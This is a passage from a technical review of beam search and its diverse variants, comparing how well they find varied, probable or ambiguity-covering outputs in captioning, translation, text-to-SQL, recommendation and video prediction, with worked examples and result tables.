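| Questions, QuoRef | 48.7 / 32.6 | 52.2 / 30.1 | 58.2 / 31.2 |
| Questions, DROP | 23.0 / 34.2 | 26.6 / 32.8 | 33.8 / 35.6 |
| Summaries, XSum | 16.3 / 36.6 | 20.5 / 36.3 | 37.2 / 37.7 |

Diverse beam search again produced more varied outputs but lowered the oracle score. On QuoRef, increasing the number of groups from five to ten hardly changed distinct-2 (53.1) but lowered the oracle score much further, to 26.1. Sampling improved the best output on two of the three tasks, by just over a point each time.

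Sampling did little better than ordinary beam search on the passage about Hillsboro, Oregon, where beam search had pruned the opening that led to a question about Intel. Nine of ten samples with p = 0.8 were questions about which city is the fifth largest in the state, and five of them were identical. The tenth was about the county seat. The search that Xu and colleagues propose also produced questions about Intel and the region's nickname, the Silicon Forest. But it returned more questions per passage than the other methods, which gives it an advantage on oracle scores.

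### Recommendations

Beam search can also recommend products if a model represents each product as a short sequence of codes. In *MindRec*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the next item a customer would review on Amazon. Some of the codes give the item's category, and four more identify it within the catalogue. Unlike the models discussed so far, this one can fill in those four codes in any order, starting with the ones it is most confident about.

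The study compared three versions of beam search on 5,000 customers who had reviewed art supplies: ordinary beam search, one that removes exact duplicates, and one that also penalises similar sequences. The table shows how many customers' next item appeared on each version's list, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Search | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 139 | 150 | 159 | 167 |
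| Without exact duplicates | 140 | 169 | 182 | 186 |
| With a penalty for similarity | 140 | 171 | 182 | 186 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from removing exact duplicates, which also produced much of the gain in the 2013 translation experiments. The duplicates probably have a similar cause, since this model can reach the same item by filling in its codes in several orders.

The penalty for similarity then added two customers to the top 3 and none to the top 5 or top 10, although it was a strong one:

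new score = score × (1 − log(1 + ρ))

Here ρ is the largest share of codes that a sequence has in common with any sequence already chosen. With natural logarithms, a sequence that shares three of its four codes with a chosen one keeps 44% of its score. The difference is too small to support Gao and colleagues' conclusion that discouraging similar sequences gives the best accuracy and variety.

Near-duplicates may also do less harm in a list of recommendations than in a list of captions. Two items with similar codes are still different products, and a customer who doesn't want one set of brushes may want the other. The test counts only one item as correct for each customer, so it can't show whether a more varied list would have appealed to customers in other ways.

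### Video prediction

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorlds*, measured the most extreme repetition of any of these experiments. Their models predict what a robot's camera will record, given the opening images and the robot's movements. Each predicted frame is a sequence of 80 tokens, so a ten-frame prediction has 800.

Before training a model with reinforcement learning, researchers used it to generate four predictions for each of 16 inputs from BridgeV2, a set of recordings of real robots. With ordinary beam search, two predictions for the same input differed on average at 0.28% of their 800 positions, or about 2. With diverse beam search, they differed at 30.32%, or about 243. The ordinary predictions looked nearly identical, while the diverse ones differed in the robot's gripper and the appearance of objects.

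Each prediction then received a higher reward the more closely its frames matched the real recording. The gap between the best and worst of the four rewards averaged 0.000064 for ordinary search and 0.0087 for diverse search. The average reward was slightly lower for diverse search (−0.1435) than for ordinary search (−0.1404).

The best diverse prediction may not have been better than the best ordinary one either. In a group of four, the highest reward exceeds the average by a quarter to three quarters of the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. The best diverse prediction therefore had an average reward between −0.1414 and −0.1370, compared with about −0.1404 for the best ordinary one.

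### Why near-identical predictions teach a model little

The training method makes a prediction more probable if its reward is above the average for its group, and less probable if it is below. The size of the adjustment depends on the prediction's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)

If all four predictions have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. When rewards differ only very slightly, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the differences, so a small gap in rewards doesn't necessarily make the adjustment small. In a group of two, rewards of −0.1400 and −0.1401 give advantages of about +0.71 and −0.71, almost the same as rewards of −0.14 and −0.20 would.

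The adjustment is small because most of it cancels. Suppose two predictions share 798 of their 800 tokens. Training raises the probability of the shared tokens because they occur in the better prediction, and lowers it by nearly the same amount because they occur in the worse one. The cancellation isn't exact because tokens after the first difference follow slightly different prefixes. The remaining adjustment mostly affects the tokens that differ, and a reward gap of 0.0001 is weak evidence about which of them are better.

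Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They write sᵢ for the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make prediction i more probable, and Rᵢ for its reward. For a group of G predictions, the part of the adjustment that comes from rewards is proportional to the sum, over all pairs, of

(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) × (sᵢ − sⱼ)

A pair therefore contributes nothing if its rewards are equal or if both predictions would change the model in the same direction. The reverse doesn't follow, because contributions from very different pairs can point in opposite directions and cancel.

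Wu and colleagues tested whether this affected the final models by training with each kind of search for 200 updates and evaluating the resulting models on 128 recordings per dataset. They also trained with four independent samples per input. The scores are LPIPS over 32 predicted frames. LPIPS measures how visibly the predicted frames differ from the actual recording, so lower is better. RT-1 also contains recordings of real robots, and RoboCasa is a simulation.

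| Predictions used in training | RT-1 | BridgeV2 | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.1734 | 0.1448 | 0.1971 |
| Independent samples | 0.1739 | 0.1442 | 0.1919 |
| Ordinary beam search | 0.1690 | 0.1424 | 0.1906 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.1565 | 0.1421 | 0.1877 |

Training on near-duplicates still helped on all three datasets, more than training on independent samples did. Diverse beam search reduced the error by a further 7.4% on RT-1, 0.2% on BridgeV2 and 1.5% on RoboCasa. The measurements of token disagreement came from BridgeV2, where making the predictions differ a hundred times as much barely changed the final model. The two search methods also divided the beam differently, so variety may not explain all of the gain on RT-1.

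### Large gains in variety, small gains in quality

The next table compares diverse beam search with ordinary beam search across the text experiments. The percentages are relative changes in the scores given above. Variety means distinct-4 in the first four rows, the number of different two-word sequences for the summaries, and distinct-2 for the questions about a passage.

| Task | Change in variety | Change in oracle score |
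|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | +137% | +2.7% |
| Captions, PASCAL-50S | +193% | +6.3% |
| Questions about photos | +134% | +4.5% |
| English–French translation | +72% | +1.8% |
| Summaries, lattice paper | +49% | −3.0% |
| Questions about a passage, QuoRef | +7% | −7.7% |

Part of the contrast comes from the measures. Replacing one word in the middle of a sentence creates up to four new four-word sequences, so distinct-4 can rise sharply after minor changes. The oracle score depends only on the best candidate, and an ordinary list of 20 often already contains a reasonably good one. The workers' caption preferences show that people can value a varied list more than the oracle score suggests.

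Another comparison by Vijayakumar and colleagues suggests that much of the gain in quality doesn't require variety. They tested the 2015 method of Li and colleagues, which penalises text that would be probable whatever the input. On COCO, its distinct-4 was 6.10, barely above the 5.67 of ordinary beam search, but its best caption scored 27.94. Its improvement over ordinary beam search was four fifths that of diverse beam search, which produced more than twice as many different four-word sequences. In English–French translation, Li and colleagues' method produced less variety than diverse beam search but had a slightly higher oracle score, 18.86 against 18.77.

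## What a list of near-duplicates hides about ambiguity

A varied list can show that one meaning has several wordings, that the input has several correct meanings, or that the model has split its probability between a right answer and wrong ones. "We will meet in front of the bank" and "We shall meet in front of the bank" are two wordings of one meaning. Changing "bank" to "bench" gives a second correct meaning, unless the context rules it out. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of wrong answers. When asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a language model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not.

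A reader can't tell which case applies by looking at how much two strings differ. The two drug answers differ by one letter, while two paraphrases may share hardly any words.

The probabilities also don't show whether the input is ambiguous. Stahlberg and Kumar (2022) point out in *Jam or Cream First?* that when a model gives two translations a probability of 0.5 each, both may be correct, or only one may be. In the earlier pronoun example, the model gives "He" 0.65 and "It" 0.35. The German sentence may allow both pronouns, or the context may determine the right one in a way the model has not learned to use. The same doubt applies to the varied captions for crowded photos.

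### Why agreement within a beam is weak evidence

In the pronoun example, all four texts from beam search begin with "He". An estimate from this list would give "It" a probability of 0%, even with each text weighted by its probability, although the model assigns it 35%. Among ten random samples, an average of 3.5 would begin with "It", and the chance that none would is only 1.3% (0.65¹⁰).

Agreement among the outputs is evidence of the model's confidence only if an unconfident model would be unlikely to produce it. The next table varies the probability of "It" and keeps the six wording choices the same.

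| Model's probability for "It" | "It" texts in a beam of width 4 | Chance that ten samples all begin with "He" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 11% |
| 0.35 | 0 | 1.3% |
| 0.44 | 0 | 0.3% |

The beam gives the same unanimous result in every row, so its agreement shows only that "It" has a probability below 0.45. Ten unanimous samples are more informative, because they would occur less than 5% of the time if "It" had a probability above 0.26.

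A beam can also exaggerate a less likely reading. In the second pronoun example, "It" had a probability of 0.12 and only one possible wording, while "He" had a probability of 0.88 spread over 64 texts. A beam of width 5 returns the "It" text and four "He" texts, and those four have a combined probability of 0.084. Weighted by probability, "It" makes up 59% of the list, about five times its share in the model. A reading's share of the list depends more on the probability of its few most likely wordings than on its total probability.

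### Database questions with two valid answers

Readings are hard to count in real translations, but easier to count when the output is a database query. Programs that turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, can run each query and compare the results. Two queries that look different but retrieve the same data then count as one reading.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023) built AmbiQT, a collection of over 3,000 questions that each have two valid SQL queries. For example, a question about an arena's capacity is ambiguous if the database has one column for seated capacity and another for standing capacity. They took an existing collection of questions with one answer each and changed the databases, such as by replacing a column with two whose names were synonyms. Other questions were ambiguous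 about which table to use, whether to combine (join) two tables, or whether to calculate a total or look up a stored one.

Bhaskar and colleagues examined the five best queries from T5-3B, which was trained for this task and used a beam width of 10. Both readings appeared for 11.7% to 27.8% of questions, depending on the type of ambiguity, and at least one appeared for 57.9% to 86.8%. Some lists didn't include both readings because the model couldn't write a correct query at all. But even among lists with at least one valid query, only 20% to 38% included both readings.

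One question was about the names of high school students and how many friends each had, and the database had separate columns for full names and given names. Three of the five queries used the given name and differed in how they joined or grouped the rows. The other two used name columns that did not exist. None used the full name. Widening the beam generally made coverage worse, because the extra hypotheses were mostly variants of the preferred reading.

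In *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity*, Jiang, Mitsopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same collection, again with a beam width of 10 and five queries per question. The table shows how often both readings appeared among the five queries. The T5-3B rows come from the 2023 experiments.

| Model | Method | Ambiguous column | Ambiguous table | Ambiguous join |
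|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | Beam search | 11.7% | 21.9% | 27.8% |
| T5-3B | Top-p sampling | 2.5% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Beam search | 10.6% | 17.2% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sampling | 11.8% | 17.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Beam search | 16.4% | 23.8% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Sampling | 14.4% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Beam search | 32.4% | 29.5% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Sampling | 20.7% | 22.4% | 21.6% |

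The largest model does best, but it still misses a reading for about 70% of the questions with ambiguous columns or tables. Sampling is often worse than beam search, the reverse of the pronoun example. The explanation in both studies is that the model gives nearly all the probability to one reading at the token where the two readings diverge.

The sampling results support this explanation. If the two readings had probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, five samples would contain both 88% of the time. For questions with ambiguous joins, Qwen3.6-27B produced at least one valid query for 90% of questions but covered both readings for only 22%, so the second reading must usually have had a probability much lower than 0.35. If its probability were 0.02, five samples would include it less than 10% of the time.

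Beam search can find such a reading because it has to return different strings. If the preferred query has few probable variants, the beam has room for queries that express the other reading. SQL allows some variation in wording, though less than English. Jiang and colleagues found beams with queries that differed only in a final semicolon, formatting marks around the code, or the order of table joins.

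These questions also show a limit of looking for ambiguity in a model's outputs. Bhaskar and colleagues designed the two readings to be about equally relevant to the question. When a model gives one reading almost all the probability, even an accurate summary of its probabilities would hide the ambiguity.

### Questions that are ambiguous in ordinary English

AmbiQT is partly artificial, since few real databases have two copies of a table under different names. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, make this criticism and offer a collection with 846 more realistic databases and 1,277 ambiguous questions written by people. It covers three kinds of ambiguity:

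- **Scope.** "What activities does each gym offer?" may ask for a separate list for each gym, or for the activities that all the gyms have in common.
- **Attachment.** In a request for "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire" contract, the condition may apply to both groups or only to the editors.
- **Vagueness.** A question about who issued a financial product may refer to the bank, the branch or both.

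Saparina and Lapata ran four language models with a beam width of 5. The beam contained every valid reading for only 0.1% to 1.7% of the ambiguous questions. Llama 3 70B found 28.0% of the readings of ambiguous questions, but it answered 65.5% of questions correctly after people rewrote them to have only one meaning.

The contrast is greatest for scope ambiguity. Llama 3 70B answered 91.8% of the clear versions correctly, so it could usually write either query when the question was clear. For the ambiguous versions, it found 41.6% of the readings. Each ambiguous question has two readings, so the average list contained 0.83 of them. Almost no list contained both, so about four lists in five must have contained exactly one.

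The missing reading was also predictable. Among the model's correct queries for scope questions, 81.4% treated each gym separately. For attachment questions, 97.3% applied the condition to both groups. Such a preference can be reasonable if most people mean the same thing by the question, but a user who means something else would not find that reading in the list.

When instructed to give every reading, the same four models and two from OpenAI still gave all of them for only 0.1% to 1.9% of questions. Jiang and colleagues report higher figures for beam search on the vague questions, 6.3% to 13.8%, but they removed the reading that combines the other two, so a list needed only two readings to count as complete.

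Even a much larger supply of samples can miss most of the valid readings. In its main comparison on these questions, *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) drew 200 samples per question. On average, these sets of samples contained at most 42% of the valid readings. No method that chose from those samples afterwards could recover the rest.

### How correct translations compete for probability

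As explained earlier, ordinary models make equally good words share probability. Stahlberg and Kumar trace this to softmax, the formula that turns a model's raw scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. If token w has score z_w, its probability is

P(w) = e^(z_w) / (sum of e^(z_v) over every token v in the vocabulary)

The probability lost to ambiguity accumulates over a sentence. If there are two equally good words at each of 20 positions, every full translation has a probability of at most 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. An empty translation with a probability of one in 100,000 would then be the most probable output.

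Their alternative, the model described earlier that scores each token separately, replaces softmax with a sigmoid:

σ(z_w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_w))

The result estimates whether w can continue a valid translation. Training is harder to arrange, because the data usually contains only one translation per sentence and doesn't show which other words would also have been correct. For each position, where y is the word in the human translation, training minimises

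−log σ(z_y) − α × (sum of log(1 − σ(z_w)) over every other token w)

The first term raises the score of the translator's word, and the second lowers the scores of all other words, including those another translator might have used. A small α weakens the second effect.

A short calculation shows why α matters so much. If translators use a certain word in a fraction q of cases, the value that minimises the average loss for that word is

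σ = q / (q + α(1 − q))

With α = 1 this equals q, as with softmax. With α = 0.2, a word used half the time gets 0.83 instead of 0.5. Twenty such words in a row have a combined score of about 0.026, far above the score of an empty translation, which translators almost never use.

Experiments support this. Stahlberg and Kumar trained models of both kinds, compared beam search of width 4 with an exact search for the model's highest-scoring translation, and reported the results in BLEU.

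| Output layer | German–English, beam search | German–English, exact search | English–German, beam search | English–German, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 39.6 | 23.7 | 39.4 | 15.6 |
| Separate sigmoids, α = 0.2 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 37.2 |

In German–English, exact search loses 15.9 points with softmax, largely because its translations are too short, but only 0.2 with sigmoids. The sigmoid model is slightly worse than the softmax model under beam search at this setting, so its improvement under exact search isn't because it translates better in general.

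Stahlberg and Kumar also tested whether ambiguity was responsible. They generated artificial English-like translations of German sentences and controlled how much the translations of the same word varied. With softmax, exact search performed worse relative to beam search as this variation increased. With sigmoids, the decline was much smaller at α = 0.2 but severe again at α = 1.

Separate scores remove the competition, but they don't necessarily show why a model's probability is split. With α = 0.2, the formula above would give "He" and "It" scores of 0.90 and 0.73 instead of 0.65 and 0.35. Those scores would be the same whether the German sentence was truly ambiguous or the model had failed to use a clue in the context. The experiments also didn't measure how many meanings a list contained.

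### Grouping outputs by meaning

Uncertainty about wording can drown out uncertainty about meaning. The usual measure of how widely probability is spread is entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads out:

entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all outcomes)

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these three answers is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, with an entropy of 0.33. Semantic entropy is entropy calculated over meanings in this way.

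In the pronoun example, the entropy over all 128 texts is 4.78. Grouping the texts by pronoun reduces it to 0.65, so 86% of the total comes from wording. Semantic entropy calculated from the four beam search texts alone would be zero.

The procedure has three steps.

1. Draw several answers at random, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model trained to recognise implication makes this decision.
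3. Add up the probabilities within each group and calculate the entropy over the groups.

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the grouping decisions by hand and agreed with 92.7% of those on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of those on CoQA, a set of questions about passages. A more recent variant, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

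On TriviaQA, ten samples contained 1.89 different meanings on average when the model's answer was correct and 3.89 when it was wrong. Variety in meaning is therefore a useful warning sign when a question has one right answer. Farquhar and colleagues compared methods over 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one 79.0% of the time, compared with 69.1% for entropy over strings and 50% for guessing.

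The grouping depends on what counts as the same answer. For a question about when a television service was launched, the program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. The method also can't detect an error that a model makes every time, because then all the samples agree.

Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording, but it doesn't show whether several meanings are correct or only one is and the model is unsure which. For "He" and "It", it is 0.65 in either case. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) equates semantic entropy with the aleatoric uncertainty of a single model. Measuring the epistemic part would mean comparing many models that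 fit the training data about equally well, which is impractical for models with billions of parameters. Calling semantic entropy aleatoric assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, so some of this uncertainty may still result from what the model failed to learn.

### Where beam search gives the better estimate

For short answers, beam search can give better confidence estimates than sampling. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten samples for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. When the model's answer was two to four tokens long, 30% to 50% of the samples exactly repeated an earlier one. For answers of eight or more tokens, about 17% did.

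Nine copies of "Paris" in ten samples suggest that its probability is near 0.9, but a program with access to the model's probabilities can read that number from a single copy. With the same amount of computation, beam search returns ten different strings. For a short factual question, these are more likely to be different answers than different wordings of one answer.

Fadeeva and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a chosen answer by how much the model's other possible answers differ from it in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling estimates the true average difference, U, by averaging over M samples. Their alternative averages over M beam search outputs, weighted by probability. Comparing the errors of the two estimates shows when beam search does better.

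1. Let m be the covered probability mass of the beam, a the average difference for outputs on the list, and b the average for outputs not on it. Then U = ma + (1 − m)b.
2. The beam estimate is a, so its error is (1 − m) × |a − b|.
3. Sampling is right on average, with a typical error of σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences.
4. The beam is therefore more accurate when (1 − m) × |a − b| < σ/√M.

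Calculating b requires listing all the other outputs, so Fadeeva and colleagues derive a condition that depends only on m, using |a − b| ≤ 1 and σ ≤ ½. The condition is m > 1 − 1/(2√M), or m > 0.842 for ten outputs. With Gemma 3 4B, 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions met this condition, as did 30% to 40% of the questions with answers of up to three tokens.

The last step doesn't prove the stated conclusion. Because ½ is the largest possible σ, the condition only ensures that the beam's error is below the largest typical error sampling could have. Suppose the beam's ten outputs cover 0.9 of the probability and all agree with the chosen answer, while all other outputs disagree. The beam's error is 0.1, but the typical error from ten samples is √(0.9 × 0.1/10), or about 0.095, so sampling is slightly better even though 0.9 exceeds the condition's threshold of 0.842.

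A correct guarantee needs a lower limit on σ. The variance σ² is at least m(1 − m)(a − b)², the contribution from the difference between the two groups. Substituting this limit into the comparison gives m > M/(M + 1), or m > 0.909 for ten outputs. At most 22.7% of the questions can have met this threshold.

However, neither threshold is necessary. The beam can be accurate with low coverage if the outputs missing from the list mean much the same as those on it, because a and b are then close, but the error can be large if the missing outputs have a different meaning. In the pronoun example, all ten beam search outputs begin with "He", so the estimated difference in pronoun is 0 when the true value is 0.35. Ten samples typically have an error of 0.15.

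The benchmark results don't depend on the theorem. Fadeeva and colleagues tested six models on six sets of short-answer questions. Their score measures how well a program does when it discards the most uncertain answers first. A score of 1 means it discards answers in the best possible order, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The table gives average scores over the six sets for the method described above.

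| Model | Ten samples | Ten beam search outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-trained | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruction-trained | 0.327 | 0.355 |

Many of these gains are within the margins of error reported for the individual scores, but their direction is consistent. Across five methods of this kind on each model, beam search scored higher in 29 of the 30 comparisons and tied in the other. It also raised semantic entropy's average score for Gemma 3 4B from 0.401 to 0.472. Some of the scores behind the averages fell, including the one in the table's third row for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, which dropped from 0.626 to 0.611.

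On the two question sets where Fadeeva and colleagues examined answer length, the advantage of beam search became negligible when answers were about seven tokens long. Diverse beam search, which forces the candidates apart, usually gave worse estimates than ordinary beam search. For these estimates, a list needs to contain the answers that carry most of the probability, and those may all be similar.

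### How far to trust a beam

As noted earlier, a reading missing from a list can have at most the probability that the list doesn't cover. If a reading is on the list, the model's probability for it is between r and r + (1 − m), where r is the total probability of the listed outputs with that reading and m is the total probability of all the listed outputs.

For the four "He" texts, r and m are both 0.062, so the probability of "He" could be anywhere from 0.062 to 1, and the agreement among the texts is almost useless as evidence. If ten short answers have a total probability of 0.95 and all mean "Paris", their agreement is informative because the probability of "Paris" must be at least 0.95. The calculation requires the probabilities of complete outputs before any correction for length, and any mistakes in grouping the outputs carry over into the result.

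A list with high coverage of the model's probability can still omit the reading the user meant. If a model gives 0.98 probability to one reading of an ambiguous database question, a beam of near-duplicates may accurately reflect that preference, and ten samples will probably all use the same reading. A user who meant the other reading gets the wrong data from both methods, and would need one that looks for ambiguity in the question and the database instead of in the model's probabilities.

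## Changing the search so that candidates differ

Most methods for making candidates differ change the search but not the model. This also makes them useful as experiments, because any change in the list of candidates must come from the part of the search that changed.

### A penalty for siblings

*Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation* introduced a penalty for siblings, which are extensions of the same prefix. The search ranks the extensions of each prefix by probability and lowers their scores:

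new score = score − γ × rank among siblings

The score of each prefix's best extension drops by γ, that of the second best by 2γ, and so on. Suppose a beam of width 2 holds "he" (0.6) and "it" (0.3), and after either word the model gives "is" a probability of 0.5 and "has" 0.3. With γ = 1, the scores are as follows.

| Extension | Probability | Score | Rank among siblings | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
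| he is | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1 | −2.20 |
| he has | 0.18 | −1.71 | 2 | −3.71 |
| it is | 0.15 | −1.90 | 1 | −2.90 |
| it has | 0.09 | −2.41 | 2 | −4.41 |

Ordinary beam search keeps "he is" and "he has", but with the penalty it keeps "he is" and "it is". Any γ above 0.18 would have the same effect, because "he has" scores 0.18 higher than "it is" before the penalty.

A longer text needs a larger γ. Take the earlier example in which "He" has a probability of 0.65 and "It" 0.35, six wording choices follow, and the beam has width 4. Ordinary beam search loses "It" at the second wording choice. With γ = 0.3, it loses "It" at the third. Any γ above 0.42 keeps an "It" text to the end, and γ = 1 produces a list with two texts for each pronoun. (This assumes that the search uses the penalty only to choose extensions and carries the unpenalised score forward, as the published formula implies.)

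With γ = 1, the differences between the four texts move from the end to the beginning, where only the pronoun and the first wording choice vary. After that, every hypothesis gets its most probable continuation, because no second-ranked sibling can overcome the penalty.

The penalty only encourages the search to keep extensions of different prefixes, and those prefixes may be near-duplicates. If the beam holds "He is big" and "He is large" but no prefix that starts with "It", the penalty can't bring "It" back.

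Li and colleagues tested a fixed γ and a small network that chooses γ for each input. The network picks from a set of values, such as 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and training rewards choices that lead to a high BLEU score. The table shows BLEU scores for the chosen output.

| Task | Ordinary beam search | Fixed γ | γ chosen for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Dialogue, with reranking | 1.88 | 2.21 | 2.32 |
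| Long dialogue replies, with reranking | 1.17 | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| English–German | 19.8 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| English–German, with reranking | 21.5 | 22.1 | 22.4 |

In translation, a fixed penalty is nearly useless without a reranker. Li and colleagues suspect that a fixed γ helps some sentences slightly but is too large for others, which cancels the benefit. This would explain why choosing γ for each input helps. The dialogue scores are very low because a good reply may share few words with the one in the film script. Human judges preferred the replies produced with γ chosen for each input in 62% of comparisons and those from ordinary beam search in 16%.

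### Dividing the beam into groups

Diverse beam search, the method that Vijayakumar and colleagues propose, reserves places in the beam.

1. Divide the B places into G groups of B/G places each.
2. At each step, extend the first group exactly as ordinary beam search would.
3. Extend the second group using only its own hypotheses, and lower the score of any extension that resembles what the first group has just chosen.
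4. Do the same for each remaining group, comparing it with all earlier groups. Then move on to the next token.

In general, the search adds λ times a measure of dissimilarity to each score, where λ sets the strength of the effect. The simplest version is the Hamming penalty, which counts identical tokens at the same position:

new score = score − λ × (number of earlier hypotheses that chose this token at this step)

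In the first step of the pronoun example, with four groups of one hypothesis each and λ = 0.5, "He" scores −0.43 and "It" scores −1.05 without a penalty.

| Group | Score of "He" | Score of "It" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.43 | −1.05 | He |
| 2 | −0.93 | −1.05 | He |
| 3 | −1.43 | −1.05 | It |
| 4 | −1.43 | −1.55 | He |

Group 3 can extend only its own hypothesis, so its text will begin with "It" no matter how many "He" texts score higher. An opening therefore needs to be selected only once, whereas ordinary beam search can discard it at any later step.

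The results are worse for the wording choices. At each one, groups 1 and 3 use the usual wording and groups 2 and 4 use the alternative. The finished list contains the most probable "He" text (0.0180), the most probable "It" text (0.0097), and two copies of the least probable of the 64 "He" texts (0.0054), which uses the alternative wording all six times.

Vijayakumar and colleagues remark that continuing to penalise shared words may be harmful once two texts have diverged enough, and they tried a penalty that fades as differences accumulate. The plain Hamming penalty still had the best oracle scores.

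A different λ doesn't solve the problem in this example. With λ = 0.05, all four groups produce the same text. With λ = 1, each pronoun gets two of the four places, but the stronger penalty makes the list less varied, because it contains only the most probable of all 128 texts and the least probable, each twice. Real vocabularies offer more than two tokens at each step, so groups are less likely to produce the same text, but they sometimes do. Meister and colleagues print five translations of "Die Wahrheit zu sagen ist aber kein Verbrechen" from diverse beam search with a penalty strength of 0.4, and four of them are "But telling the truth is not a crime."

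### A weak guarantee and an easy way around the penalty

The first group never receives a penalty, so it is an ordinary beam search of width B/G. The most probable text on the final list is therefore at least as probable as the best one from that narrower search. The narrower search has width 4 when 20 places are split into 5 groups, and it is greedy decoding when each group has one hypothesis, the setting that Vijayakumar and colleagues prefer.

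The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary beam search with the full width B. In the earlier example of a search error, "It" had a probability of 0.12 and only one possible wording, and a beam of width 5 found this text. Diverse beam search with five groups and λ = 0.4 would begin all five texts with "He" and miss that text. On real photos, as described earlier, diverse beam search found more probable captions on average, but the method doesn't ensure this.

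The Hamming penalty also depends on the exact position of each word. Suppose the first group produces "We will meet in front of the bank." The table shows the total penalty for three other sentences, ignoring capital letters.

| Sentence in the second group | Tokens in the same position | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| We shall meet in front of the bank. | 8 | 8λ |
| We will meet in front of the bench. | 8 | 8λ |
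| Then we will meet in front of the bank. | 0 | 0 |

Adding one word at the start moves every later word by one place, so the third sentence repeats the whole first sentence without penalty. The two groups also reach the ambiguous noun at different steps, so both can choose "bank" without penalty. Counting shared word sequences regardless of position, as Gimpel and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

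Diverse beam search is much faster than the method of Gimpel and colleagues, which runs a complete search for each candidate. The second group can choose its first token while the first group chooses its second token, so a text of T tokens takes T + G time steps instead of T × G. For 20 tokens and 20 groups, that is 40 steps instead of 400.

### Drawing distinct texts at random

Random sampling produces each reading in proportion to its total probability, but it can produce the same text more than once. Beam search avoids repeats but favours readings with a few highly probable wordings. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) combines the two in stochastic beam search. This method draws B texts without replacement, which means drawing one according to the model's probabilities, removing it, rescaling the remaining probabilities and drawing again.

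The method uses Gumbel noise, a random number equal to −log(−log U), where U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If you add independent noise to the log-probability of every possible text, each text's chance of having the highest total equals its probability under the model. The B texts with the highest totals are B draws from the model without replacement.

There are far too many texts to score every one, so the search assigns noisy scores to prefixes. A prefix's score is the highest noisy score among its completions. This maximum follows the same distribution as the prefix's log-probability plus Gumbel noise, so the search can sample it without listing the completions.

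The best extension of a prefix must then have the same score as the prefix. To arrange this, the search draws a provisional noisy score g for each extension, finds the largest one, Z, and adjusts them all, where S is the score of the prefix:

adjusted score = −log(e^(−S) − e^(−Z) + e^(−g))

In the pronoun example, suppose the empty prefix has a score of 0 and the noise is 0.30 for "He" and 1.20 for "It". The provisional scores are then −0.13 and 0.15, and the adjustment changes them to −0.25 and 0. "It" is now ahead, and one of its completions will finish with a score of exactly 0.

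An opening that gains an advantage from random noise has to keep it in later steps. If the search drew new noise at every step without passing on the old, an improbable opening would need a favorable draw each time. With a 0.3 chance of surviving each draw, it would survive six with probability of about 0.0007, however probable the complete texts are under the model. Kool and colleagues call their alternative a "soft commitment" because the opening keeps its advantage but higher-scoring ones can still displace it.

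Pruning does not change the result of this search, because a prefix is discarded only when B others score higher, and each of those has a completion that scores higher than anything the discarded prefix could produce. In the pronoun example, four draws include an "It" text about 83% of the time, whereas ordinary beam search of width 4 never returns one.

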